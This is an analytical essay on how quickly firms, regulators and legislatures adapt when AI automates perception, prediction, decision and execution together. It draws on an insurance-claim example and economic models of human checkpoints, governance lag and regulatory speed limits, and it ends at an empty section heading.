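# How fast institutions adapt when perception, prediction, decision and execution are automated together

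## The question, the two main answers, and how a lag is measured

Automation transfers work from people to machines. People then have to decide who may approve what the machine produces, who answers for its mistakes and who can stop it. Firms, courts, regulators and legislatures make these decisions, and they have often made them after the machine was already in wide use. Economists and historians have studied this delay for steam, electricity and computers, which mostly took over one kind of work at a time. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now gather information, interpret it, choose a response and carry it out in a single process.

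Experts disagree on whether this leaves institutions less time to adjust. Some expect institutions to have only a few years to adjust to AI, compared with decades for earlier machines, while others expect it to take decades again. Neither camp has really addressed whether, if the time is shrinking, the cause is that the functions are automated together or only that AI spreads quickly.

### Four functions and a dented car door

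The vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the tasks a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Shorter names for these are perception, prediction, decision support and execution.

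Handling a car insurance claim involves all four functions. When a driver claims for a dented door, someone has to look at the damage (perception), estimate the repair bill and the odds of fraud (prediction), choose whether to pay, refuse or offer less (decision support), and send the money (execution). Mechanisation, in the form of typewriters and cheque-printing machines, sped up execution and left the rest to staff. With digitisation, a database holds the policy and a program computes the payout, but an adjuster still inspects the door and a manager still signs. Under joint automation, the driver uploads three photographs, and software prices the repair, scores the claim for fraud, approves it and instructs the bank, with no human step in between.

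The number of functions that a system performs without a human step between them is its span. The photograph-to-payment system has a span of four. If the insurer makes a manager approve each payment, the span falls to three, and the manager's approval is a checkpoint, meaning a point where a person does the work or must approve it before it continues. (Economists have begun to model the AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output.)

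Span is a crude measure because a count from one to four leaves out how far each function is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues treated each function as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system could sit at a different level on each. A manager who reads every file and one who clicks "approve" three hundred times an hour both count as one checkpoint, so span will overstate human control wherever approval has become a formality.

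Joint automation is also older than AI. A household thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a setting, decides whether heat is needed and switches the boiler on or off, without anyone approving the steps. It needed no new regulator because the decision is trivial and mistakes do little harm. AI can now extend this arrangement to decisions that used to require a trained person, such as whether a claimant is lying.

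That matters for institutions because the people who move a process along can also notice its faults. In the digitised claims office, an adjuster, a clerk and a manager all handle the file, and any of them may notice that the estimates for older cars look too low. Their disagreements leave notes and emails that an auditor can find later. Parasuraman and colleagues noted more generally that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. If the insurer removes all three people, it loses three chances to notice the low estimates. On the other hand, software can log every step it takes, which the adjuster never did, and a regulator with access to the logs might spot the underpayment sooner. We therefore have to measure whether a longer span speeds up or slows down the discovery of a fault, because reasoning alone can't settle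 it.

### The time institutions take and the time they have

Authority is the recognised power to make or approve a decision, with responsibility for its result. Oversight means checking how people use that authority, with the power to stop, correct or reverse that use. An institution is an organisation or body of rules that assigns authority and oversight, such as a firm, an agency, a court, a regulator or a law.

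Before automation, the manager of a claims office could approve payments up to some limit, and auditors, an ombudsman and an insurance regulator oversaw the office. When software approves the payments, the power to decide passes to whoever set the thresholds. That person may be an engineer at a supplier, and there may be no rule that makes the engineer responsible. Adaptation means closing such gaps in a way that works in practice.

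The adaptation lag is the time from a material deployment to a working change in authority or oversight. It has three parts, which add up:

adaptation lag = observation lag + response lag + compliance lag

The observation lag runs from deployment to reliable evidence of the effects. The response lag runs from that evidence to a binding change in rules, authority or funding. The compliance lag runs from the binding change to a change in practice. Suppose the insurer switches its system on, and eighteen months later an ombudsman shows that it underpays the owners of older cars. Eighteen months after that, the regulator orders insurers to have a person review every disputed estimate. The insurers need another year to hire and train the reviewers, which brings the total lag to four years.

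The lag is compared with the adaptation window, which is the time from deployment until serious harm occurs or the deployment becomes very costly to reverse. The insurer might dismiss its adjusters and close its inspection sites two years after deployment. If a regulator then wanted inspections back, the workforce would have to be rebuilt.

Institutions can end up in a worse position even when the two quantities move in the same direction. The following numbers are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

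| Years (invented) | An earlier machine | A jointly automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Observation lag | 15 | 1.5 |
| Response lag | 15 | 1.5 |
| Compliance lag | 10 | 1 |
| Adaptation lag | 40 | 4 |
| Adaptation window | 45 | 2 |
| Window minus lag | +5 | −2 |

Institutions in the right-hand column work ten times faster than those in the left, but they finish two years late, while the slower ones finished with five years to spare, because the window has shrunk by a factor of more than twenty. We therefore can't conclude much from evidence that regulators react faster than they used to unless we also measure the window.

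The arithmetic shows only whether protection arrives before or after the damage, so a shortfall in years doesn't measure harm. One month of a system that cuts off people's income is worse than two years of one that underpays a few thousand motorists.

It is hard to fill in such a table with real dates. The start date depends on how deployment is defined. A historian who dates it from the first commercial use will find a longer lag than one who waits until a tenth of the industry has adopted the machine. Some institutions never adapt, so their lag has no end date. The window is even harder to date, because if a regulator acts early and prevents the harm, nobody observes when it would have come. Successful cases therefore tend to drop out of the record, and the failures that remain make institutions look slower than they are. Lag and window are also not independent, because a firm that expects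 a strict rule may hold back its deployment.

### Liu's three governance lags

The idea that institutions trail technology is about a century old. The American sociologist William Ogburn named it cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and techniques change first, and the laws, customs and habits that depend on them catch up later. Legal scholars now use the term "pacing problem" for the widening gap between fast technical change and slower legal and institutional adjustment. The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge and set out in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its consequences, and has become hard to change by the time they are clear. The observation lag, or the time it takes for consequences to become visible, may therefore use up most of the period in which the technology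 is still easy to change.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to machines that perceive, decide and act. Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied-AI work at a research institute in Shenzhen, uses "embodied AI" to mean intelligent systems with physical bodies, from industrial robots to humanoids. He defines governance lag as the delay and "capability mismatch" between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with its consequences, and he divides it into three parts.

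Observational lag is the time it takes for deployment, and its effects on particular tasks, to become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time institutions take to begin a substantive response once someone has verified the signal. Distributive lag is the time it takes for support to reach the workers or regions that lose out. The three often follow one another, but Liu notes that they need not, since wages can come under pressure even in a sector where the use of robots is plainly visible.

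He counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, if a regulator or competition authority formally opens a review, if a funded adjustment scheme starts, or if real help reaches the people affected. A minister's speech or an early round of consultation does not end the measured lag. Without a test like this, a government could cut that lag to a week by publishing a strategy.

His intervals overlap with the ones defined above but do not coincide with them.

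| Interval | Begins | Ends | Nearest term in Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation lag | Deployment | Reliable evidence of effects | Observational lag, nearly the same |
| Response lag | That evidence | A binding change of rule, authority or funding | Institutional lag, which can end sooner, when a formal review opens |
| Compliance lag | The binding change | Changed practice | None |
| Outside the adaptation lag | Measurable effects on wages, hours or regional jobs | Arrival of support | Distributive lag |

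Counting a formal review as the end of institutional lag can shorten the measured lag by years. A competition authority can open an inquiry in a month and take four years to bind anyone, yet on Liu's count the lag would be one month. The stricter end point, a binding decision, suits a question about authority and oversight because opening an inquiry changes neither. Distributive lag concerns who bears the losses, which is a separate question. A country could completely fix its oversight of warehouse robots and still pay displaced packers nothing.

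Liu also warns against reading any lag by itself. A regulator may respond at once to the deployments it knows of, yet know of only a twentieth of all deployments. Alongside each lag, he would report how often firms must file data, how late the data arrive and what share of deployments they cover.

Liu gives three reasons why embodied AI should strain institutions more than earlier automation did. The first is that improvements can be reused. An engineer who improved an older factory robot improved one line in one plant. Robots that share a general model can share the improvement, so once a capability is good enough, it might spread through software updates faster than rule-makers for each sector can follow. The second reason is that changes to work can be hard to see. In Liu's warehouse example, mobile robots take over internal transport while workers go on picking, packing and dealing with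 exceptions. Every worker still has a job, so the employment statistics do not change, though the content, pace and hours of the job do. The third reason is that control tends to lie with the suppliers of models, computing power and platforms, while accidents and job losses occur at the sites that use the machines. An inspector who visits the warehouse may find nobody there who can alter the system's behaviour.

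These reasons are sensible, but only the third bears directly on who holds authority, and none isolates the effect of combining the four functions. Reuse is an argument about speed, and a general model that only perceived would spread just as quickly by software update. The visibility problem would arise with any machine, however narrow, that takes over part of a job. So even an account centred on machines that perceive, decide and act leaves open whether combining those functions affects the lag.

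Liu's argument also lacks measurements, as he makes fairly plain. His figures are for conventional industrial robots: 177 per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024, and 295,045 new installations in China, 54% of world demand. He treats these as an indicator of the base into which more general machines might spread. Data on general-model robots themselves "remain thin", and most such systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use. Physical deployment could stay slow because it needs capital, safety certification and work on each site. Liu sketches how a trigger for regulatory review might work, for instance when the operating hours of autonomous systems rise by more than 20% in a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%, but he says that no one has validated the thresholds. He draws no causal claim from his two historical illustrations,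 late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, because they involve so much else (war, repression, fiscal crisis). Nobody can yet use his framework to measure an embodied-AI lag, but it does list the dates to collect.

### A few years, or decades again

The best-known case for a short window is a four-sentence statement that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised in July 2026. The signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). More than 200 people had signed at publication, including sixteen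 Nobel laureates. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and the signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right.

Korinek put the claim about the window for adaptation most sharply. In the organisers' press release, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), he said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years", and that people who wait for certainty will act too late. His argument also contains a reply to the Collingridge dilemma: if the evidence arrives at about the same time as the technology becomes entrenched, institutions should be built before the evidence arrives.

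The statement is good evidence that economists who agree on little else share the worry, but poor evidence of how long the window is. Its four sentences are full of "may" and "could" and give no measurement, and Korinek's "few years" is a remark in a press release. He was on leave at Anthropic, an AI company, when he made it, and KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) counts executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. People at these companies see the technology early but also have an interest in its importance. The organisers said almost nothing about automating the four functions together. Agrawal came closest when he warned against relying on institutions that suited a world before "high-fidelity prediction", but prediction is only one of the four.

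The economics writer Noah Smith, whom a friend had asked to sign, raised a different complaint in the title of his Noahpinion reply, *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. The title is an old joke about how politicians reason, but it points to a real weakness, since a short window is a reason to hurry but doesn't help anyone choose which institution to build.

Some forecasts give the short window conditional support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, notes that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. The term roughly means systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level. If those forecasters are right, institutions would have to prepare much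 faster or be overtaken by events. The same report gives evidence against a short window. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires deployment as well as capability, so the respondents seem to expect decades to pass between machines being able to do the work and being used for all of it. The wording of the question alone can shift such answers by ten or fifteen years, but that would not close the 69-year gap.

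The opposing answer starts from that gap. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change a great deal. They argue that the large effects arrive only after a new method has become a product, people have adopted the product, and organisations, norms and laws have changed around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model raises only the first. In slides that accompanied the argument, Narayanan summarised the later stages as "Adoption happens at human speed".

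Safety is one limit on how fast institutions adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty applications in which organisations use statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores and insurance risk. Most used decades-old regression models. More complex models could fail in ways that testing had missed. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. Medical device regulators are deliberately slow so that they can catch such failures.

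The other limit is organisational change. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners had to rebuild the factory first, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to need similar time with AI. They were unimpressed by a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, because the same study put its use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that releasing a technology (deployment) doesn't mean its use has spread (diffusion). Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

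Those usage figures are now more than a year old, and they describe people consulting an assistant rather than systems that act by themselves. The evidence on the fifty applications shows that organisations are slow to adopt complex models, but not that they are slow to remove people from the process. An agency can connect a simple formula to its payment system and let it flag, decide and collect without a person between the steps. For oversight, the absence of a person may matter more than how old the statistical method is.

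The guide makes concessions that its critics tend to overlook. It accepts that developers can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and that users have lost the buffer that slow rollouts gave them, but says this has made diffusion only slightly faster. It also says that its whole thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves, and that if one part of the thesis fails, the rest will too. On policy, it favors institutions that can react nimbly to unforeseen effects, which a signatory of the July statement could also endorse.

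The two camps are partly discussing different timescales. Korinek is concerned with the window institutions have to adapt, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with the pace at which organisations absorb a technology, and they infer a long window from it. The inference holds if serious harm requires wide and deep use, because slow adoption then delays the harm as well as the benefits. It fails if a few deployments can do serious harm, or become irreversible, while most firms are still running pilots. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, as a case that led to new curbs, but those curbs came only after the crash. The dispute therefore depends less on how fast AI spreads on average than on how much use has to accumulate before it causes serious harm, and that threshold probably differs a good deal between a chatbot,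 a benefits office and a power grid.

### Speed and span

Even if a researcher found that the window had shrunk, this would not show that joint automation was responsible, because speed and span usually change together. The general models that let one system handle all four functions also reach customers as software, over existing connections. An insurer that buys the photograph-to-payment system therefore gets both a longer span and a faster rollout. If the regulator then falls behind, either could be the reason.

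"Speed" here can mean either the pace of spread, which is the months or years a technology takes to go from first use to common use, or the cycle time, which is the minutes or days a single case takes from photograph to payment. A test has to hold the pace of spread roughly constant, because a narrow tool can spread just as fast as a broad one. It should not hold the cycle time constant. Cases move faster because nobody stops to look at them, so the shorter cycle is one way span could do damage, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect.

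For machines that act in the physical world, longer span may go with slower spread. Cotra and Narayanan discuss why in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: a self-driving car or a booking agent has to fail under real conditions before its makers can improve it, collecting those failures takes time, and people are reluctant to serve as test subjects. A system that only predicts can learn from old records. Adding execution may therefore slow the rollout and lengthen the window, and a comparison that ignored this would make joint automation look safer than it is. If longer span instead always went with faster spread, naive comparisons would exaggerate the effect of span.

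The cleanest test would randomly assign an insurer's incoming claims to two routes that use the same software in the same months. A person would have to approve each decision before payment on one route but not on the other. The researchers would plant a known fault, such as a tendency to underprice repairs to older cars, and record how long the company takes to notice it, change its procedure and make the change last. The technology would spread at the same pace on both routes, so a difference in those times would come from the missing approval step. But the trial would measure how one firm corrects itself over weeks, so it couldn't be used to estimate how long a legislature would need.

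For public institutions, researchers have to rely on comparisons that nobody planned, such as two agencies that introduced similar systems in the same years but only one of which kept a caseworker in the loop, or a single agency that removed the caseworker and later restored the role. But organisations choose where to drop the human step, and they tend to choose work that looks simple or that they are under pressure to make cheaper. A poor outcome may then reflect that pressure more than the span of automation.

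The right remedy depends on the cause. If institutions fall behind because systems spread too quickly, a government can phase in deployments without changing their design. If the cause is span, a slower rollout only postpones the problem, and the remedy is to restore a checkpoint, even in a system that spreads slowly. Both camps rely on long historical comparisons, but these cannot separate the two causes, because the factory motor of 1900 and the claims software of 2026 differ in span, pace of spread, and the law and regulation surrounding them.

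## What economic models predict

Unlike historians, modellers can hold the pace of a technology's spread fixed and change only how many steps are automated together. Economists have modelled when a firm will remove the people who stand between automated steps, and how fast a regulator should let a risky technology grow. Neither kind of model estimates how many years institutions take to adapt. The first kind does give a reason why firms might suddenly remove human checkpoints when the automation is only moderately reliable.

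### When a firm stops checking

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps that a firm must complete. The firm chooses one of three modes for each step. In a manual step, a person does the work. In an augmented step, a person briefs the AI, which does the work, and then checks the result. In an automated step, the AI does the work and passes the result straight to the next AI step without anyone checking it. A step can be automated only within a chain of AI steps, because a person always checks the result of a lone AI step.

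AI completes a step correctly with probability q, and the worker keeps briefing and checking until the result is right. If that takes 4 minutes per attempt and q is 0.5, the worker needs two attempts on average, or 8 minutes. For a chain the formula is

expected cost of a chain = time to check its last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The model multiplies the steps' probabilities of success because every step has to succeed in the same attempt. Adding a step to the automated chain therefore lowers the odds of success without adding a check. If the firm gives the step to a person instead, the chain ends there and the firm pays for another check or for manual work.

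This can lead a firm to assign AI a step that people do better. Demirer and colleagues give a three-step example, measured in working time.

| Step | By hand | One check | q | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | A person, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | A person, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | AI with a check, 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the cheapest method for each step separately, the total cost is 35.4. If it chains all three steps, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain fails in about three attempts out of four, but each failure costs only 4 in checking, and the firm no longer pays 25 for the first step. The firm automates the second step even though AI gets it wrong 70% of the time, and nobody checks that step directly because putting a person there would break the chain.

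The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a process has two steps that AI does fairly reliably and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, and the process takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are next to each other, a single check covers both, and the total falls to about 24. Two offices with the same tasks and software could therefore end up with different numbers of checkpoints if they order the tasks differently.

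Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two datasets. The first was O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks for more than 850 occupations. They identified the tasks AI already performs using the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude by task. O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order. The second dataset was a catalogue of 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, listed in an order documented by practitioners. It has no information on AI use, so they gave each step the label of the most similar O\*NET task, which marked only 4% of steps as done by AI.

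AI steps clustered together. The average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than random reshuffling would produce. Among similar tasks in comparable occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did an adjacent one, but whether it did a task two places away made no detectable difference. AI also did fewer steps in business processes where the suitable steps were scattered, but there was no clear effect of this kind in the occupations.

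The obvious weakness is that a language model invented the task order, and a model that tends to put similar tasks side by side would create clusters by itself. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts, and found that the method largely recovered the known order of the business processes and of eight event logs. The clustering in the documented processes is also reassuring, though the evidence is thin.

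The data do not show whether a person looked at the work between two AI steps, which is a more serious limitation for the question of oversight. Demirer and colleagues count a task as done by AI whether the conversation automated it or only assisted with it. If someone asks Claude for an outline, reads it, and then asks for a draft, that counts as a run of two AI steps even though a person checked the work in between. The clusters fit the theory, but they aren't evidence that firms have removed checks, and Demirer and colleagues claim only associations. Most runs were a single step anyway, since the average length was 1.45 steps.

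### An insurance claim with four steps

In the claim for the dented door, each of the four functions is one step. Each step takes 10 minutes by hand and 4 minutes to check, and AI has the same q at every step. These times are invented, and the figures that follow are calculated from them using the model.

A step given to AI takes 4/q minutes, which is less than 10 minutes once q passes 0.4. Two steps under one check take 4/q² minutes, compared with 8/q for two separate checks, so combining them saves time once q passes 0.5. Putting all four steps under one check takes 4/q⁴ minutes, compared with 8/q² for two checked pairs, so it saves time once q passes about 0.71.

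| q at each step | Cheapest arrangement | Checkpoints | Expected minutes of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | People do all four steps | 4 | 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | AI does each step, with a check after each | 4 | 40 falling to 32 |
| 0.5 to about 0.71 | Two chains of two steps | 2 | 32 falling to 16 |
| Above about 0.71 | One chain of four steps | 1 | 16 falling to 4 |

As the software's reliability rises from just under 0.5 to just over 0.71, three of the four checkpoints disappear, in two jumps. At 0.71 the whole chain comes out right in only one attempt out of four, but the insurer still prefers it because rejecting a bad result costs little.

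The jumps would also be hard to see from outside. At each threshold, the old and new arrangements require the same staff time, so that time does not jump when the number of checkpoints halves. Staff spend about 16 minutes per claim both just below and just above 0.71, but above it they spend all of that time at the end of the process. A regulator who monitored hours of human review would see a smooth decline, and would have to ask where in the process the reviews take place to notice the change.

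An audit can go out of date in the same way. If an insurer audits its system when the software has a reliability of 0.49, it tests a process with four checks. A better version, with a reliability of 0.72, would run in a process with only one check, and the earlier audit would be of little use for estimating the errors that reach customers.

Here span has an effect that does not depend on how fast the technology spreads, because the jumps happen at particular levels of reliability. Speed still determines the time between them. If reliability rises slowly over twenty years, a regulator can study the two-check process for a decade before the last jump. A single software update that raised q from 0.49 to 0.72 would cause both jumps at once. In practice an industry would probably cross each threshold gradually, since Demirer and colleagues allow for firms that use the same AI with different success.

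### What the last check has to catch

These predictions depend on Demirer and colleagues' assumptions that when the final output passes a check, it and every earlier step are right, and that the check takes as long for ten steps as for one. If either assumption is false, the predictions about oversight would be quite different.

For the first, the table assumes that AI is right 90% of the time at each of the insurer's four steps and that the checks miss some faults. It shows the share of finished claims that still contain a fault, again calculated from assumptions.

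| Arrangement at q = 0.9 | Bad results that each check misses | Finished claims with a fault | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four checks | 10% | 4% | 17.6 |
| One final check | 10% | 5% | 5.8 |
| One final check | 50% | 21% | 4.8 |

If the final check catches faults as reliably as each of the original four, the insurer loses very little by dropping the other three. But a person who sees only a customer's name and a payment of £640 may miss half of the faults in the estimate behind it, in which case one finished claim in five is wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often real supervisors miss errors.

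The last column can also mislead. A poor check takes less time than a good one because the checker sends fewer claims back. An insurer that managed its office by minutes per claim would mistake a failing check for an improvement, and the observation lag would grow.

The long-run part of the model makes the first assumption harder to accept. There, Demirer and colleagues let the firm redraw its jobs, and wages rise with the skill a job requires. A chain requires only the skill to check its last step, so the lowest-cost insurer would replace its adjusters with people who know how to verify a payment. Yet the model assumes that these same people will catch a bad estimate of a bent door frame. Restoring a real check becomes expensive once the adjusters have left, so the adaptation window may close at about the time the weakness appears.

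Demirer and colleagues also assume that each new attempt is independent of the last. This assumption fits random errors, but if the software systematically underprices repairs to older cars, it will return the same low estimate every time the checker sends the claim back.

Demirer and colleagues concede in a footnote that checking time could grow with the length of the chain. They note that chaining would still save money as long as the extra checking costs less than doing the added step on its own. In the insurance example, two extra minutes of checking for each additional step would raise the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.71 to about 0.91. With four extra minutes, checking a chain would take as long as checking its steps one by one, and the insurer would never chain anything. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) contains a model of this kind,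 in which workers spend time validating every task that AI completes, so no checks disappear. Like Demirer and colleagues' model, it assumes that validation removes every error from the final output.

An average checking time can hide differences between cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which analyses the automation of governance work, notes that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. Four minutes might be plenty to check a claim for a scratched bumper, while a disputed write-off needs an hour. Longer checks only protect people if the insurer pays for them. If it allots four minutes to a check that needs ten, it will have a cheap automated chain that misses errors.

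Checking the output only after the final step is also a problem when that step is an action. For the insurer, the final step is the payment, so the money has gone before the worker checks. In the model, a failed attempt wastes only four minutes. If recovering a wrong payment takes the insurer another 30 minutes, a single chain takes the least time only when q reaches about 0.96, rather than 0.71. Below that, approving claims before paying them is faster. At q = 0.9, for instance, with recovery included, approval before payment takes 13 minutes per claim and the single chain takes 22.

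But if the customer has to chase the error, the insurer saves those 30 minutes and the comparison is again 10 minutes against 6, which favours the chain. Between 0.71 and 0.96, a firm that leaves customers to deal with its mistakes would therefore remove a check that it would keep if it had to deal with them itself. A liability rule could keep the checkpoint in place without mentioning AI. It would work poorly for harms that money can't undo and for customers who never find out that they were underpaid.

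### Weak links and unreorganised firms

The multiplication in the chain formula comes from an older theory with the opposite implication, Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the gasket that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that output in such models is a product of the inputs, so it collapses if one is missing. If three functions in a process work 99% of the time and a fourth works 50% of the time, the process succeeds less than half the time, and improving the first three hardly helps. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's point that when some links become more reliable, improving the remaining links, including those that people still provide, becomes more valuable.

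On this view, automating more functions together delays deployment. A company that sells a system to handle claims from photograph to payment has to get four functions right, not just one as with fraud scores. If each function is right 95% of the time, the system would fail on nearly one claim in five. Institutions would then have more time to prepare before it arrives, even if software updates can be delivered instantly.

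Whether this model or the chain model fits a case depends largely on how much harm a failure does. An insurer can reject a bad estimate and run the software again, so an unreliable step only means some extra checking, whereas a hospital cannot rerun an operation. Dangerous uses may still be automated early, because the risk of failure delays automation only if the organisation that deploys the system bears the consequences. A benefits agency that wrongly stops someone's income, for example, may not lose anything for months.

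Organisation can also be the weak link. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled firms in which each practice makes the others more valuable. Flexible machines are more profitable when a factory also makes short production runs, holds little stock and changes its products often. A firm that buys the machines but keeps its old routines may gain almost nothing, so firms do best to change many practices together. AT&T's slow move to automatic telephone switching is a historical example. For the insurer, software that settles claims in a minute is worth little if each claim still waits for a weekly legal review.

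In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time and several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism, and it can raise pay while automation is only partial. The mechanism also changes the value of automating the next task, so a firm may have to adopt several tools as a bundle even though each tool improves smoothly. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans calls such adoption "lumpy".

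The focus mechanism is the best argument in this literature that fewer checkpoints could improve oversight. An adjuster who no longer types in policy numbers can spend twenty minutes on a suspicious estimate instead of five. The argument holds only if the employer leaves the freed time with the adjuster, and Gans himself warns that the remaining work may go to fewer people.

The two theories make similar predictions about the timing of deployment. Demirer and colleagues and Gans and Goldfarb both expect automation to advance in jumps, with functions automated in bundles. A weak link delays the jump, and fixing it may allow several functions to become automatic together. Years of disappointing pilots are therefore poor evidence that the change will be gradual once it comes.

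Growth economists apply a version of the same argument to whole economies. Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarise a result by Jones and Tonetti. Software is about 2% of US output. If AI made software production infinitely productive, and inputs could not easily replace one another, total output would rise by only about 2%, because the tasks AI had not automated would limit it. Korinek, who warned of a short adaptation window, finds conditions for explosive growth in work with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden, but Autor notes that their way of combining tasks rules out bottlenecks by construction. The two results differ largely because they make different assumptions about how easily plentiful inputs replace scarce ones, and how easily they would do so with AI is still unknown.

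A bottleneck that limits output does not necessarily limit harm. A system that wrongly rejects claims can do damage in its first month even if it adds almost nothing to national income. Autor writes that we "know almost nothing" so far about whether AI requires firms to reorganise at all, but adds that history suggests it does.

### How fast a regulator should let a technology grow

In models of regulatory speed, delaying a technology also delays its benefits, so waiting is worthwhile only if people learn or prepare something in the meantime. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) modeled a society that learns about the risks as time passes, and found that gradual adoption is best. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) call this kind of learning "learning by waiting" and combine it with "learning by doing", in which wider use reveals the technology's effects.

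The best policy depends on whether a technology's effects become known with time or only through use. In an invented example, a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. At full scale it brings a gain of 10 a year if good and a loss of 20 a year if bad, for ten years, and nobody can reverse its deployment. Deploying it fully at once has an expected value of −50. If its effects become known after a year whether or not anyone uses it, the best choice is to wait, which has an expected value of 45. If only use reveals its effects, the best choice is a trial at a tenth of full scale, which has an expected value of 35.5, even though a bad technology would stay in place at that scale.

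A firm that collects the gains and bears none of the losses would value immediate full deployment at 50 and the trial at 45.5, so it would skip the trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this kind of situation. Their firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and either ignores some of the harm to others or gains disproportionately from success.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale at each date and revises it as evidence comes in, and the firm may choose any scale up to that maximum. The limit is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the firm knows and however skewed its incentives are within their framework. The intuition is that the firm is more eager than society to expand, so if it stays below the limit, it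 probably has a reason that society would share, and the regulator can leave it alone.

The paper also proves that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that both offers that guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it halfway. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to relent has little reason to obey.

Koh and Sanguanmoo include preparation in the same framework by letting a bad technology become a good one as laws, institutions or technical safeguards develop. They assume that this gets harder as the scale of deployment grows. Slower deployment then allows time to adapt as well as to learn. They don't estimate how quickly institutions develop, so the model can't determine whether the limit should last six months or fifteen years.

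The model also omits two of the three parts of the adaptation lag. The limit exists from the first day, it changes as soon as the regulator learns something, and the firm can't exceed it, so only the observation lag remains. A real regulator needs the legal power to set the limit, a way to measure scale, and inspectors to enforce the limit. A regulator who knew of only a twentieth of deployments, as in Liu's warning, could not apply the limit to the rest.

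The model represents scale as a single number, so it does not distinguish speed from span (how many steps are automated together). If the regulator caps the number of claims that an insurer may settle automatically, the insurer can still remove three of its four checkpoints while staying under the cap. A limit on span would have to restrict the removal of checkpoints, for instance by letting the insurer drop only one at a time, on a small share of claims, with an audit before it drops the next.

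Neither kind of model covers a firm that cuts staff as it grows, which could leave its regulator knowing less. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that greater scale never reduces what the regulator knows. But an insurer that removes its adjusters as it expands also loses the people who notice odd estimates, so ten times as many claims may produce fewer reports of trouble.

### A simulation of late regulation

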